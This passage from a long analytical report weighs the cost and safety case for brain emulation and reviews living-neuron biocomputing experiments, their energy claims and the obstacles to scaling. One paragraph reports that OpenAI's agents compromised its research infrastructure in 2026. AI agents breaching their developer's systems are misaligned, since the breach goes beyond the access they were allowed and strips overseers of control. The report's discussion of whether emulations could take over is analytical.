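These figures undo much of the original case for emulation. Salamon equated a four-year lead with 4,000 years of thinking because she imagined emulations running a thousand times faster than people. At five times human speed, it would be 20 years. The workforce would also have to be small. The memo uses a forecast that the world would have AI chips equal to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One per cent of them could run 20 emulations, which at top speed would do the work of about 100 people. This would cost $7 billion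 a year, enough to hire far more than 100 living safety researchers.

The price of chips is the input most likely to change, and computers may be far cheaper if emulation arrives in the 2040s. A hundredfold fall in the cost of memory and computing would bring an hour of emulated thinking down to $80, well below the professional's fee. This wouldn't make emulations competitive with AI, because AI systems would run on the same cheap chips. The speed limit could also change, since it is based on general-purpose AI chips, and hardware built for brain models might exchange signals faster.

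Distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce what a large one does, could lower the cost without better chips. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities. About 15 H100s can run at that speed, and renting them costs $30 an hour. If engineers could distill an emulated person into a network that needs only that much computing power, running it would cost less than employing the living person.

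Such a network might no longer be an emulation. It would learn to match the original's outputs, much as the language model trained on a diary matches the writer's style, and it could behave differently from the original in situations missing from its training. Engineers could reduce this danger by also training it on the activity inside the emulation, but they would still have to run the full emulation for a long time to capture how someone's beliefs change over the years. One year of its experience would cost about $70 million at top speed, and a person would have to live through that year to produce the training data. Distillation could therefore reverse the conclusion about cost, but it would also weaken the reason for wanting an emulation.

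The weakest inputs to the memo's calculations are those nobody has measured, especially how much detail an emulation needs. The AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices containing the calculations, and the author describes them as rough. But even if an emulation cost a tenth of the memo's estimate, it would still cost more than a professional and thousands of times more than a language model.

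### What a long halt would change

Even a slow, expensive emulation can be useful if no better system is allowed to run. The case for emulation is therefore strongest if governments stop the development of more powerful AI and use the time to emulate some trustworthy people. The memo estimates the value of early spending on emulation in that scenario.

Suppose that AI-assisted researchers need T months to build an emulation, that the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and that early spending brings the emulation forward by Δ months. The spending matters only if the halt would have collapsed in the period it saves, and the chance of that is approximately:

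h × Δ × e^(−hT)

If the halt is very stable, the emulation arrives in time anyway. If it's very fragile, it collapses before the emulation is ready, with or without the extra money. Early spending helps most in between, when h equals 1/T. The memo takes T as 12 months and guesses that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months, or about nine days. In the best case, that gives a 0.9 per cent chance of making the difference. The memo lowers this to 0.3 per cent, since the halt probably won't have the ideal stability. It then assumes a 1 per cent chance of a world in which such a halt exists and emulations are useful, and a reduction of ten percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if they arrive in time:

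0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 3 in a million

The formula is sound, but the answer depends almost entirely on the guesses. Someone who gives the useful halt a 10 per cent chance gets a result ten times as large. The nine-day figure also applies only to a halt that begins after AI can do most of the research. In the memo's estimate, early work is nearly worthless because this AI would soon redo it.

If governments stopped AI at its present level, people would have to do most of the work on emulation themselves, and money spent now could save years. The halt would have to last for decades, into the late 2040s on Schons's central estimate, and longer to copy a particular person. It would also have to cover AI based on the brain, or the emulation research it was meant to protect could restart the AI race.

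Support for some kind of slowdown has reached the leading companies. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI has also paused some of its own work, though on a far smaller scale than a worldwide halt lasting years. After its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, it stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems. Over the next week, the computing power its researchers used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but increased use on other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop. OpenAI concludes that computing power freed by new controls will naturally be put to other uses.

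### Could the research produce a more dangerous AI first?

Emulation research might do harm by leading to neuromorphic AI first. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AI as the most dangerous of three kinds of human-level AI. AI built from scratch could have a clean design that helps engineers give it the values they choose. An emulation would have a messy design but would come with human values such as compassion. Neuromorphic AI could lack both a clean design and human values.

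Bostrom was less definite about whether emulation or AI built from scratch is safer, though he seemed to lean towards AI built from scratch. He expected it to become the most powerful kind eventually, because the brain's structure limits how far anyone can improve an emulation. If emulation came first, humanity would therefore have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one, first to emulation and then to AI built from scratch. A push for emulation might also produce neuromorphic AI instead.

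Eth replied that the second transition would be the dangerous one. The first emulation would have only human ability, and none of the world's seven billion people had managed to take over. The tangled structure of the emulation's brain would also stop it from improving itself very quickly. Emulations could then make the second transition safer by thinking faster than biological researchers and by giving AI more examples of human judgement to learn from. Eth expected society to choose unusually ethical people for copying, at least at first. He conceded that in an economy like the one Hanson described, employers would choose the most profitable workers instead, and that competition could lead companies to neglect safety.

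His argument relies on fast, plentiful emulations in the second transition but assumes a single, harmless emulation in the first. With enough hardware, one person could be copied a million times, so an emulation would not be just one more mind among billions. If hardware is so scarce that running an emulation costs $40,000 an hour, the first transition is safe, but emulations can't do much to help with the second.

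Eth agreed with Bostrom about neuromorphic AI, so he wanted to speed up only technologies that would help emulation more than neuromorphic AI. Neuromorphic AI requires understanding the brain's general principles, while emulation requires a great many details of the brain. He therefore recommended work on nanoscale probes, devices small enough to record what happens inside the synapses of a living brain. He admitted that such probes would help neuroscience in general, which makes it hard to be sure which kind of AI they would bring closer.

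Some critics conclude that emulation research is harmful on balance. They argue that an emulation is safe only when it's almost complete, because a mind that lacks some part of human emotion or learning may not have human values. But a partial emulation could be useful to AI developers much earlier. An accurate model of how one type of neuron learns, for example, might suggest a better way to train artificial networks. Progress will be uneven, so researchers will probably understand some of the brain's methods years before they can emulate a whole person. AI companies have the money and skill to exploit those methods first. Emulation researchers may also be tempted to fill the gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, which can make a model more capable without making it more human.

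A project could try to copy the brain without learning how it works, but researchers have to test and correct their models, and they learn from doing so. It could try to keep its results secret, but that is difficult when the work takes thousands of people and many years. It could also leave out the rules of plasticity, which would keep the most useful knowledge away from AI developers, but the emulation would then be unable to form lasting new memories.

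The memo reaches a much less alarming estimate by looking at the past. It credits neuroscience with a direct part in only two of the major advances in artificial networks, the original idea of the network and a design for processing images. Most of the others, including the transformer design behind today's language models, owed it little or nothing. The memo allows neuroscience 3 per cent of future AI progress and calculates that $100 million would be about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant research:

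0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The investment would therefore bring powerful AI forward by about a day. With less favourable assumptions, the figure rises to about four days.

This is a reasonable estimate for a modest grant, but it doesn't refute the critics. Neuroscience may have contributed little to AI because neuroscientists hadn't worked out how the brain learns, which a successful emulation project would have to do. An average over decades of partial failure is therefore weak evidence of what success would do. A project too small to speed up AI would probably also be too small to produce an emulation.

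Rapid progress in AI built from scratch makes the worry that brain research will lead to neuromorphic AI less pressing. If AI built from scratch reaches human ability in the next ten years, neuromorphic AI will probably have no chance to get there first. The worry would return if work on other AI halted for a long time while brain research continued. Mapping connectomes would then be one of the safer things to fund, because a wiring map doesn't contain the brain's rules for learning.

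## Can living neurons be made to compute?

Living neurons already follow the rules of learning that a wiring map leaves out, so biocomputing can use those rules before anyone has worked them out. But neurons in a dish have no eyes or muscles, so people have to supply a task, and software has to translate between the task and the cells. This makes the results hard to interpret, because when a dish of neurons plays a game, some of the skill may come from the software rather than the cells.

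### From stem cells to a decision

Cortical Labs sells a machine called the CL1, which keeps neurons alive on an electrode array and connects them to a computer. To make a culture for it, biologists treat stem cells with chemicals until they become neurons of the kinds found in the cortex or hippocampus. They place up to 200,000 neurons on an array of about 60 electrodes, sometimes on top of astrocytes, cells that support neurons in the brain. The neurons then take about two months to mature and connect. After that, an experiment repeats four steps:

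1. Software encodes the task as electrical pulses. For example, a distant object might become a slow train of pulses and a near one a fast train.
2. The culture responds. Neurons near the electrodes fire and set off others.
3. Software decodes the response into an action by counting spikes in chosen parts of the array. If the left part is busiest, a game character might turn left.
4. Software returns feedback as more pulses, usually a regular burst after a success and irregular pulses after a failure.

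Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, write the first three steps as one formula:

y = d(b(e(x)))

The input x describes the task, e encodes it as pulses, b is the culture's response to the pulses, and d decodes the resulting spikes into an action y. In closed-loop learning, the experimenters fix e and d before the session, so only b can change. It changes because feedback and the culture's own activity alter its synapses. If performance improves during the session, the cells must have changed. But b also changes in unwanted ways. Neurons fire spontaneously and cultures drift, so the same pulses can produce a different response an hour later.

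In reservoir computing, researchers treat the living tissue as a reservoir, a complicated system that mixes its inputs, and train an ordinary program, called a readout, to recognise which responses go with which inputs. The reservoir doesn't have to learn anything, or even be alive. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used a bucket of water as a reservoir and trained a simple readout to distinguish the spoken words "zero" and "one" by the ripples they produced. A high score from a reservoir of neurons therefore means little until someone has tried the same readout without the neurons.

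### DishBrain and Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known closed-loop experiment, DishBrain. The researchers connected neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong, in which a paddle has to meet a moving ball. Eight electrodes delivered pulses to the cells. The choice of electrode represented the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, represented its distance. Spikes in separate "motor" regions moved the paddle up or down. The cells received a regular burst lasting a tenth of a second after a hit, and four seconds of pulses at random places and times after a miss. The cells had no screen, but the researchers converted the signals into a picture of the game, as Scientific American explained.

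The team compared 239 game sessions in which living neurons moved the paddle and received the ball's position with 160 control sessions. In 80 of the controls, the array held only nutrient fluid. In 42, living cultures moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and in 38, random noise moved the paddle. Each session lasted 20 minutes. Rallies grew longer after the first five minutes only when living neurons received the ball's position, and those cultures then outperformed every control group. Human cultures started out worse than most of the controls but finished slightly ahead of mouse cultures.

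A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested whether the feedback mattered. After a miss, some cultures received the usual pulses, and others received no stimulation and then a new ball. For a third group, the ball bounced back as if nothing had happened. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved over time, so information about the ball was not enough to produce improvement.

The decoder didn't learn during play, so these results are good evidence that the cells changed. They are weaker evidence for the team's explanation, which is based on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make their sensations more predictable. Kagan and his co-authors also mention a simpler possibility, that regular bursts stabilise the connections that were just active and random pulses disrupt them. Both explanations predict better play, and the groups differed in both the amount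 and the predictability of the stimulation they received.

The skill was modest and didn't last. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) report that an average culture played about 69 rallies in 20 minutes, which means it missed the ball about once every 17 seconds, including the pauses after each miss. The cultures also seemed to relearn the game at each new session. Their skill depended partly on how the team designed their input. Over three pilot studies, the team gave the cultures increasingly detailed information about the ball, and they played best with the final version.

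The paper's conclusion that the neurons "display intelligent and sentient behavior" caused a dispute. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with thirty signatories, called the widespread negative reaction among scientists legitimate. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, denied overselling the work and said they had used "sentience" in a technical sense, to mean responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. They accepted that their introduction had left out earlier studies that the critics named. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones had already praised the experiment to the Science Media Centre, which collects expert comments for journalists, but she described what the cells did more modestly, as "simple" circuit responses.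 Her description fits the measurements and doesn't depend on an unusual definition.

### Teaching organoids, or teaching the software

Organoids are attractive as reservoirs because they have a richer structure than the flat layer of cells used in DishBrain. In 2023 Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and their colleagues introduced Brainoware, a human brain organoid on an electrode array. They played it recordings of eight men pronouncing Japanese vowels, encoded as pulses that varied in place and strength, and trained a readout to identify the speaker. The readout was right about 78 per cent of the time. The organoid seems to have done more than mix the signals, because accuracy stopped improving with training when the team gave it a drug that blocks plasticity. This result is better evidence of the organoid's role than the accuracy score, since the drug changes the cells and leaves the readout alone.

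In *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids* (Cell Reports, 2026), Ash Robbins and colleagues connected mouse organoids to a classic control problem, in which a cart has to move left and right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. A conventional reinforcement learning program chose which neurons to stimulate as training, based on how well its earlier choices had worked. Most organoids balanced the pole better with this training than with random training pulses or none, so stimulation alone doesn't explain the gain. But the program was also learning how to train each organoid, so the result can't be credited to the cells alone.

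The Braille experiment of October 2026 shows most clearly why a test without cells matters. In *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026) used a robot arm to slide a touch sensor across the 26 Braille letters, with ten passes at each of five depths. Software divided the sensor's surface into eight regions, one for each electrode, and converted the activity in each region into the number, strength, length and timing of pulses. The electrodes delivered these pulses to human forebrain organoids half a millimetre across, which the company FinalSpark makes available over the internet. A standard classifier then learned to identify the letter from the number of spikes at each electrode.

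The classifier was right 57 to 67 per cent of the time with one organoid and 83 per cent of the time with three organoids that received the same pulses. Guessing would be right 4 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the pulse settings directly to the same kind of classifier, without any organoids, and it scored 82 per cent.

The pulses therefore contained nearly all the information needed to recognise a letter before they reached any cells. Sending them through one organoid lost some of that information, and combining three organoids recovered it. The organoids received no feedback, so they weren't learning to read.

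Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids still made the system more robust. When they corrupted half of the channels in four ways, the three-organoid version scored between 68 and 83 per cent and the direct version between 55 and 67. However, they added this noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the cells never had to process it. Three organoids also provide three readings of every letter, which helps a classifier average out errors. A fairer test would corrupt the pulses before they reach the cells, or give the direct classifier three noisy copies as well. For comparison, the summary of *Braille letter reading*, a 2022 benchmark that used different data, reports about 97 per cent for a conventional artificial network.

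Researchers can also combine a trained decoder with feedback to the cells. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues tried this on a single CL1 culture in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026). They shrank handwritten digits to 16 pixels and sent them to the culture as pulses. After training a decoder on the responses, they froze it and began giving the culture feedback. In the best session, accuracy at telling 0 from 1 was 95.6 per cent.

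That figure comes from the best of 55 sessions that encoded the digits as short bursts of pulses. Four other combinations of encoder and decoder, tested in one to seven sessions each, had best scores of 51 to 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. All four had scored higher before feedback began, and one fell from 86 to 62 per cent. The feedback may have changed the culture so much that the frozen decoder no longer worked on its responses, though ordinary drift could also have caused the drop. With four digits instead of two, accuracy fell to 50.6 per cent, about twice what guessing would give.

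### Doom, robot dogs and the HIVE

Public demonstrations are harder to assess than these experiments. In early 2026 Cortical Labs publicised a CL1 culture connected to the 1993 shooting game Doom. An independent developer built the connection in about a week, which shows how easily outsiders can now program the machine. The culture did better than random firing and far worse than a skilled person. This is weaker evidence of learning than the Pong study. Doom's screen contains far more information than 60 electrodes can carry, so software has to reduce it to a few signals. Software also has to turn a few spike counts into the character's movements. If that software learns too, the play can improve while the cells stay the same. The virtual fly that walked with a worm's nervous system had the same problem.

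Headlines can also overstate what experiments showed. McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, covered the Bristol study and *Embodied Neurocomputation* by Zhou and colleagues, a collaboration between Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe. The experiments in the Zhou paper took place in a simulated grid, and the paper mentions robots only as a possible later use.

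Cortical Labs' HIVE brings together 15 CL1 units, and its immediate use is testing many cultures at once. One culture's score is too noisy to trust, so Zhou and colleagues sent the same settings to several CL1s at once and combined their scores. The cultures in HIVE remain separate. Making them into one culture 15 times as large would require connecting them, and every connection would need its own way of encoding and decoding signals.

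### Finding 12 settings out of 1,296

Before *Embodied Neurocomputation*, researchers had mostly chosen their pulses by judgement and a little trial and error. Zhou and colleagues searched for them systematically, using 26 cultures and about 4,000 hours of real-time interaction, which makes theirs the most informative biocomputing experiment so far.

The task was to find food in a grid of six squares by six. At each step the agent could move forward, turn left or turn right. A sensor reported one of three values: −1 if the smell of food was strongest to the left, 0 if it was strongest straight ahead, and 1 if it was strongest to the right or behind. The encoder turned the sensor's value x into a pulse rate F between a minimum and a maximum:

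F = F_min + (F_max − F_min) × (x + 1)/2

When the pulse rate ranged from 4 to 40 per second, "left" was sent as 4, "ahead" as 22 and "right or behind" as 40. In the later experiments, the pulses went to electrodes in the centre of the array. The decoder counted spikes in three regions, one for each action, and chose the region whose activity had risen most above its usual level. Because the three regions were equally far from the central electrodes, the culture had to develop different responses to the three pulse rates.

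The researchers varied six features of the pulses and their timing. They tried four minimum rates, four maximum rates, and three values each for the strength of a pulse, its length, the speed of the clock that timed the signals, and the number of clock ticks per step:

4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 settings

They first tested all of these on 16 cultures in short runs of 30 steps, which left a shortlist of 64. They then tested the shortlist on ten other cultures. Five ran for 150 steps without a break, and the other five ran for five episodes of 30 steps, with two minutes' rest between episodes. Twelve settings consistently beat the baselines. All twelve shared the same minimum rate, pulse strength and number of ticks per step, and they included every combination of three maximum rates, two pulse lengths and two clock speeds. The successful settings were therefore neighbours, which is more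 reassuring than if they had been scattered.

In the unbroken runs, the best cultures scored 3.6 times as much as a baseline that replayed spontaneous neural activity. In the runs with rests, they scored 5.6 times as much. With the same number of steps, they also beat a deep Q-network (DQN), a conventional artificial network that learns by estimating the future reward from each action. They scored 18% higher than the DQN in the unbroken runs and 25% higher in the runs with rests.

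To find out whether the cells were responsible, the researchers measured how often the action matched the sensor. Random choice would match a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of matches in each episode of the runs with rests:

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 per cent | 39 | 33 | 36 | 39 | 53 |
| Best 10 per cent | 35 | 35 | 36 | 38 | 42 |
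| Best 1 per cent, with left and right swapped in the decoder | 33 | 30 | 33 | 37 | 41 |
| Same settings as the best 1 per cent, no cells | 7 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The runs without cells show that the electronics alone did not solve the task. But they are a weak comparison, since a dish without neurons scores far below chance. Reassigning the decoder's three regions is a stronger test, because it uses the same recordings from the same living cells. The upward trend disappeared when results were averaged over the different reassignments. The cells' responses had come to suit the task and this particular decoder.

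The improvement was small. Even in the last episode, the top 1 per cent of cultures followed the sensor only about half the time. They matched it no more often in the fourth episode than in the first, so almost all of their gain came at the end. The top 10 per cent improved more steadily, but only from 35 to 42 per cent. Zhou and colleagues also chose these groups for their high scores, but chose the runs without cells only for their matching settings. Some of the gap may therefore be luck, and comparing the top cultures with the luckiest 1 per cent of random runs would help show how much.

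Swapping left and right should ruin the performance of a culture that has learned which way to turn, yet about two-thirds of the upward trend remained (third row of the table). Zhou and colleagues conclude that the learning came mainly from better use of "forward". This may be because the agent was rewarded for reaching food or moving to where the smell was stronger, and turning on the spot does neither. Even a correct turn was therefore followed by the random pulses meant to discourage mistakes.

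### Do neurons learn faster than software?

The most quoted result of *Embodied Neurocomputation* is that the cultures beat the DQN, but this is easy to overstate because the DQN was poorly suited to such a small problem. The sensor already indicated which way to turn, so a program needs only three rules to solve the task: turn left for −1, go forward for 0 and turn right for 1. There are just 27 ways to assign one of three actions to each of three sensor values, and a learner could store everything it needs in a table with nine entries. The researchers deliberately left out such simple methods because they wanted a rival with more complex learning.

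A DQN is also weak after 150 steps, because it starts with random settings and has to spend some of its steps exploring. DQNs normally store their experiences and learn from each one many times, but this one learned from each only once, to match the cultures. Zhou and colleagues did make the comparison fairer by testing about 9,500 configurations to find the best ones for such short training. Given up to 200 times as many episodes, the DQN levelled off at about 75 per cent of the maximum score. It needed at least four times as many episodes as the cultures to match the score they reached after five. The cultures hadn't levelled off by then, so nobody knows how high their scores would have gone.

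The earlier comparison in Pong has a similar limit. Khajehnejad and colleagues gave three conventional learning programs 70 rallies each, about as many as a culture plays in one session, and the cultures did better. The result supports the claim that neurons can learn from few examples. But Pong exists only in software, where another thousand rallies are easy to run, and conventional programs learned to play it well years ago.

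Brainoware had an advantage when training was measured in passes through the data. Talavera and Ulmann (2025) report in *Brain Organoid Computing* that the organoid needed four passes to predict a chaotic sequence of numbers about as well as a conventional network, which needed 50 passes to overtake it. But each pass takes far longer with living tissue, which has to receive each input as pulses and then respond.

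The same difference matters in the grid. With the best settings, a culture takes two or four seconds to choose an action and then receives feedback for twice as long, so each step lasts 6 or 12 seconds. The 150 steps take 15 to 30 minutes, plus any rests. The DQN trained for up to a thousand episodes, which would take a culture 50 to 100 hours. An ordinary computer can simulate them in minutes. Learning from few steps is valuable when each step is slow or expensive for any learner, as with a robot that can break, but much less so in a simulation.

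None of these comparisons includes a system that already has knowledge from earlier training. By 2026 a language model could write the three rules for the grid from a description of the task, without any practice. It would be drawing on an enormous amount of training, but a culture also starts with the learning rules that evolution built into its cells.

General ability would require cultures to do harder things, such as learning a second task faster because they had learned the first, or finding food when the sensor reports only the strength of the smell and they have to work out the direction. Zhou and colleagues tested neither, and they don't know whether their method would work with richer and continuously changing inputs.

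## Would computers made of living neurons save energy, and can they be scaled up?

Even cultures that learn only simple tasks would be worth using if they did them with far less electricity than a chip. Companies that sell biocomputing rely heavily on this argument. FinalSpark says its organoids use about a million times less energy than digital chips, according to The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*. *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* (Agarwal, 2025) quotes a Johns Hopkins University estimate of "1 million to 10 billion times".

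Such figures usually start from the brain's 20 watts. Talavera and Ulmann, for instance, compare the brain with Frontier, an American supercomputer that performs 1.35 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 24.6 million watts. Published guesses for the brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. With the highest guess, the brain gets about 900,000 times as much computing out of each watt:

(10¹⁸ ÷ 20) ÷ (1.35 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 24,600,000) ≈ 900,000

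With the lowest guess, the advantage falls to 900 times. Zhou and colleagues think such comparisons don't work, because neurons don't do arithmetic and nobody knows how to express what they do as a number of operations. Even a correct figure would leave out the energy the body uses to supply the brain, because the 20 watts doesn't include the heart, lungs and gut, whose work a machine must do for a culture.

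### The cells and the machine around them

A CL1 can house about 800,000 neurons, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. If each used as much power as a neuron in a brain, together they would need about 0.0002 watts. Zhou and colleagues measured the power draw of 67 whole units over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts, slightly more than an entire human brain uses. Nearly all of it goes to the electronics and life support, which includes pumps, gas mixing, temperature control and filters.

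*Temporal-adaptive Weight Quantization for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) lists how many neurons the brain and several neuromorphic chips sustain per watt. The CL1 would come last on that list:

| System | Power (watts) | Neurons | Neurons per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 | 86 billion | 4.3 billion |
| Loihi 2, Intel's neuromorphic chip | 1 | 1 million, artificial | 1 million |
| CL1 with 800,000 neurons | 22.7 | 800,000 | 35,000 |
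| CL1 as Zhou and colleagues used it | 22.7 | 200,000 | 8,800 |

The table shows that the brain's efficiency doesn't carry over to neurons in a dish. But an artificial neuron on Loihi 2 is far simpler than a living one, so the chip doesn't necessarily do more useful work.

Organoids have the same problem. In *To brain or not to brain organoids*, Magliaro and Ahluwalia (2023) used data on meat grown from cells, which needs similar incubators and nutrients, to estimate the power needed to keep organoids alive. An organoid weighing 0.4 milligrams would need 30 millionths of a watt, five times as much as the same mass of brain. Recording from it with a dense electrode array would take roughly 0.4 watts, more than 10,000 times the power needed to keep it alive. That is a million watts per kilogram, though this somewhat overstates the figure for large organoids, because the electronics' power use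 depends on the number of electrodes, not the weight of the tissue.

### Energy for each task

A machine that draws little power can still use a lot of energy if it is slow. Technology Decisions' *Cortical Labs launches biological data centre in Melbourne* contrasts 30 watts for a CL1 with "up to 6000 W" for a single graphics chip. Zhou and colleagues give 579 to 641 watts for an entire workstation with such a chip. Neither comparison includes what work the machines are doing.

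The grid task from the previous section allows a rough comparison of energy use. A culture's 150 steps took 15 to 30 minutes, not counting rests, so one CL1 used between 6 and 11 watt-hours. If a laptop drawing 50 watts needs five minutes to put the DQN through a thousand episodes, it uses about 4 watt-hours, even though the DQN gets 200 times as much practice and ends up with a higher score. The culture could use less energy than the laptop if the task involved a robot that takes six seconds over every step. The DQN would need at least 600 steps to match the culture, and running the laptop for that hour would use 50 watt-hours. But a network with eight hidden units hardly needs a laptop, and on a small enough chip the DQN would again use less energy than the culture.

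A culture also uses energy while it's idle, because its life support never switches off. A CL1 consumes about 99 kilowatt-hours in six months. If it makes a decision every six seconds without a break, that is about 136 joules per decision. If customers use it for only an hour a day, the energy per decision is 24 times as high. Neither figure includes the energy used during the two months of growing the cells. In *Life-cycle assessment of biohybrid neural computing systems*, Anzà, Anzà and Magliaro call for researchers to publish how they allocate this energy, since a different choice can completely change the result.

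They also argue that the fairest comparison is with a neuromorphic chip, which does the same kind of small, spike-based task. Such chips use 10 to 24 trillionths of a joule per synaptic event. Training a large language model is a poor comparison because no neuron culture does anything similar. Anzà and colleagues know of no peer-reviewed life-cycle assessment of a complete biocomputer. Such an assessment would have to count electricity, the proteins that make the cells grow, scarce metals such as the iridium in some electrodes, and the incineration of dead tissue.

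The promised energy saving is therefore untested, and the available figures are evidence against it at the present scale. Putting more cells in each machine would help, because they would share the same pumps and heaters. To match Loihi 2's neurons per watt, a CL1 would have to support about 23 million neurons, 28 times its capacity, without drawing more power.

### Getting oxygen to more cells

The obvious way to fit more neurons into a machine is to grow them in three dimensions, but an organoid has no working blood supply. Oxygen has to diffuse in from the surface, and its flow F follows Fick's law:

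F = D × ΔC/Δx

D measures how easily oxygen spreads through the material, ΔC is the difference in concentration, and Δx is the distance. Doubling the distance halves the flow, and cells along the way also use up oxygen. Vijakumaran, Anjum and colleagues (2026) report in *Air–liquid interface–centered oxygen engineering in human brain organoids* that only cells within 200 to 400 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) of the surface get enough oxygen. In a solid ball four millimetres across, this outer layer makes up 27 to 49 per cent of the volume. According to one model, a solid ball of neurons can be at most about 1.4 millimetres across. Real organoids can grow larger because their most active neurons lie near the surface, around less active cells and fluid-filled cavities.

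*Overcoming diffusion limits to advance brain organoids* (Qian, 2026) reviews several remedies that biologists are trying. Adding blood-vessel cells produces networks of tubes, but many are dead ends and nothing pumps fluid through them. Most of the tubes are less than five micrometres wide, and halving a tube's radius raises its resistance to flow 16-fold, so pushing enough fluid through would take a lot of pressure. The fluid also carries far less oxygen than blood does.

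Transplanting an organoid into a rodent's brain sustains it best, because the animal's blood vessels grow into it within weeks. This is useful for studying development, but a computer would be hard to scale if each organoid needed a living host. Other laboratories cut organoids into slices half a millimetre thick and trim them every month. These slices have kept producing neurons for at least 150 days, though the cutting is laborious and changes the tissue's shape. Soft artificial channels connected to a pump also reduce cell death, but many of these devices hold only one organoid and need custom plumbing. Qian concludes that no method yet sustains large, long-lived tissue with its natural structure.

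Today's biocomputers avoid the problem by staying small. The CL1's neurons lie in a thin layer. FinalSpark's organoids contain only about 10,000 neurons each, according to Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons*.

### Short lives and few electrodes

A CL1 keeps its neurons alive for up to six months, and in 2024 FinalSpark's organoids lasted about 100 days on average. *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter* (Tangermann, 2026) describes organoids that Paola Arlotta's team at Harvard and its partners kept alive for five years, compared with a previous record of 694 days. The organoids kept maturing throughout. The team was studying how the tissue ages, so the result doesn't show that a culture under constant electrical stimulation would last as long.

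Lifespan matters more if training is slow. Thomas Hartung, who works on biocomputing at Johns Hopkins, said in *Biocomputing* (Spichak, 2026) that a system that really learns might need several years of training, as people do. At present, the neurons would die long before that training ended.

Cultures also differ from each other, even when they come from the same cells. Zhou and colleagues started from frozen stocks of young neurons, which makes the starting cells more uniform, but they still had to run several CL1s to get one reliable score. They first sent signals in at one side of the array and read them out at the other, but later moved the input to the centre because neurons had covered the chip unevenly.

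The number of electrodes is also a bottleneck. A CL1 has 60 electrodes for 200,000 neurons, or one for about every 3,300 cells, and FinalSpark has one for every 1,250. Most of the neurons' activity therefore never reaches the computer. Denser arrays exist, but they need more power, which reduces any energy savings. *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (Barros, López Bernal and Scherer, 2026) mentions using light to control or observe neurons instead, which has trade-offs in speed and precision.

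### A trained culture can't be copied

An engineer can copy a trained artificial network onto a thousand computers in minutes, but a neuron culture stores what it has learned only in its own cells and synapses, and that learning is lost when they die. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this "mortal computation". Talavera and Ulmann describe mortal computers as systems whose hardware and software are inseparable, and note that some researchers expect them to be very efficient for that reason.

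The inability to copy a culture also affects its energy use. Training the language model GPT-3 took about 1,287 megawatt-hours, a figure that biocomputing's supporters often quote. A brain running on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, roughly 370 times less. But GPT-3 needed training only once, and its developers could then run as many copies as they liked, while every new brain needs its own 20 years. Running the copies takes energy too, so the comparison doesn't establish which uses less overall, but the difference is much smaller than a factor of a million.

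Freezing doesn't solve this. Zhou and colleagues froze their neurons before placing them on the chip, so the frozen stock preserves the cell type but nothing a culture has learned. Magliaro and Ahluwalia suggest mapping an organoid's connectome and rebuilding it in software. The copy wouldn't need an incubator, but the method faces the same obstacle as brain emulation, because wiring alone doesn't determine what neurons do. Little is lost for now, since the Pong cultures seemed to relearn the game every session anyway.

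### A brain's worth of CL1s

Some arithmetic shows how far biocomputing is from the scale of a brain. At 800,000 neurons and $35,000 per unit, matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take:

86 billion ÷ 800,000 = 107,500 units

107,500 × $35,000 ≈ $3.8 billion

The units would draw about 2.4 million watts, roughly 120,000 times as much as a brain. If each culture lasted six months, technicians would have to replace about 590 a day. If each unit held only 200,000 neurons, the number that Zhou and colleagues used, the cost of the units would rise to $15 billion. Slashdot's *World-First Biocomputing Platform Hits the Market* gives a price of $20,000 per unit for racks of 30, which would reduce the total. According to Neowin's *This is an actual "living" computer, sort of*, Cortical Labs says it could make hundreds of millions of neurons with roughly its present process but would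 need different technology to make billions.

The 107,500 separate dishes would lack a brain's structure, and every signal between two of them would have to pass through 60 electrodes at each end. These are bigger obstacles than money or electricity. $3.8 billion would be a low price for a machine with a brain's abilities, and 2.4 million watts is a tenth of what the Frontier supercomputer uses.

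The cells are cheap. Talavera and Ulmann cite a cost of as little as 36 cents to grow an organoid of 100,000 cells. At that rate, 86 billion cells would cost less than half a million dollars. Nearly all the expense, like nearly all the energy use, comes from the machine that keeps the cells alive and connects them to a computer.

### Who sells and uses them

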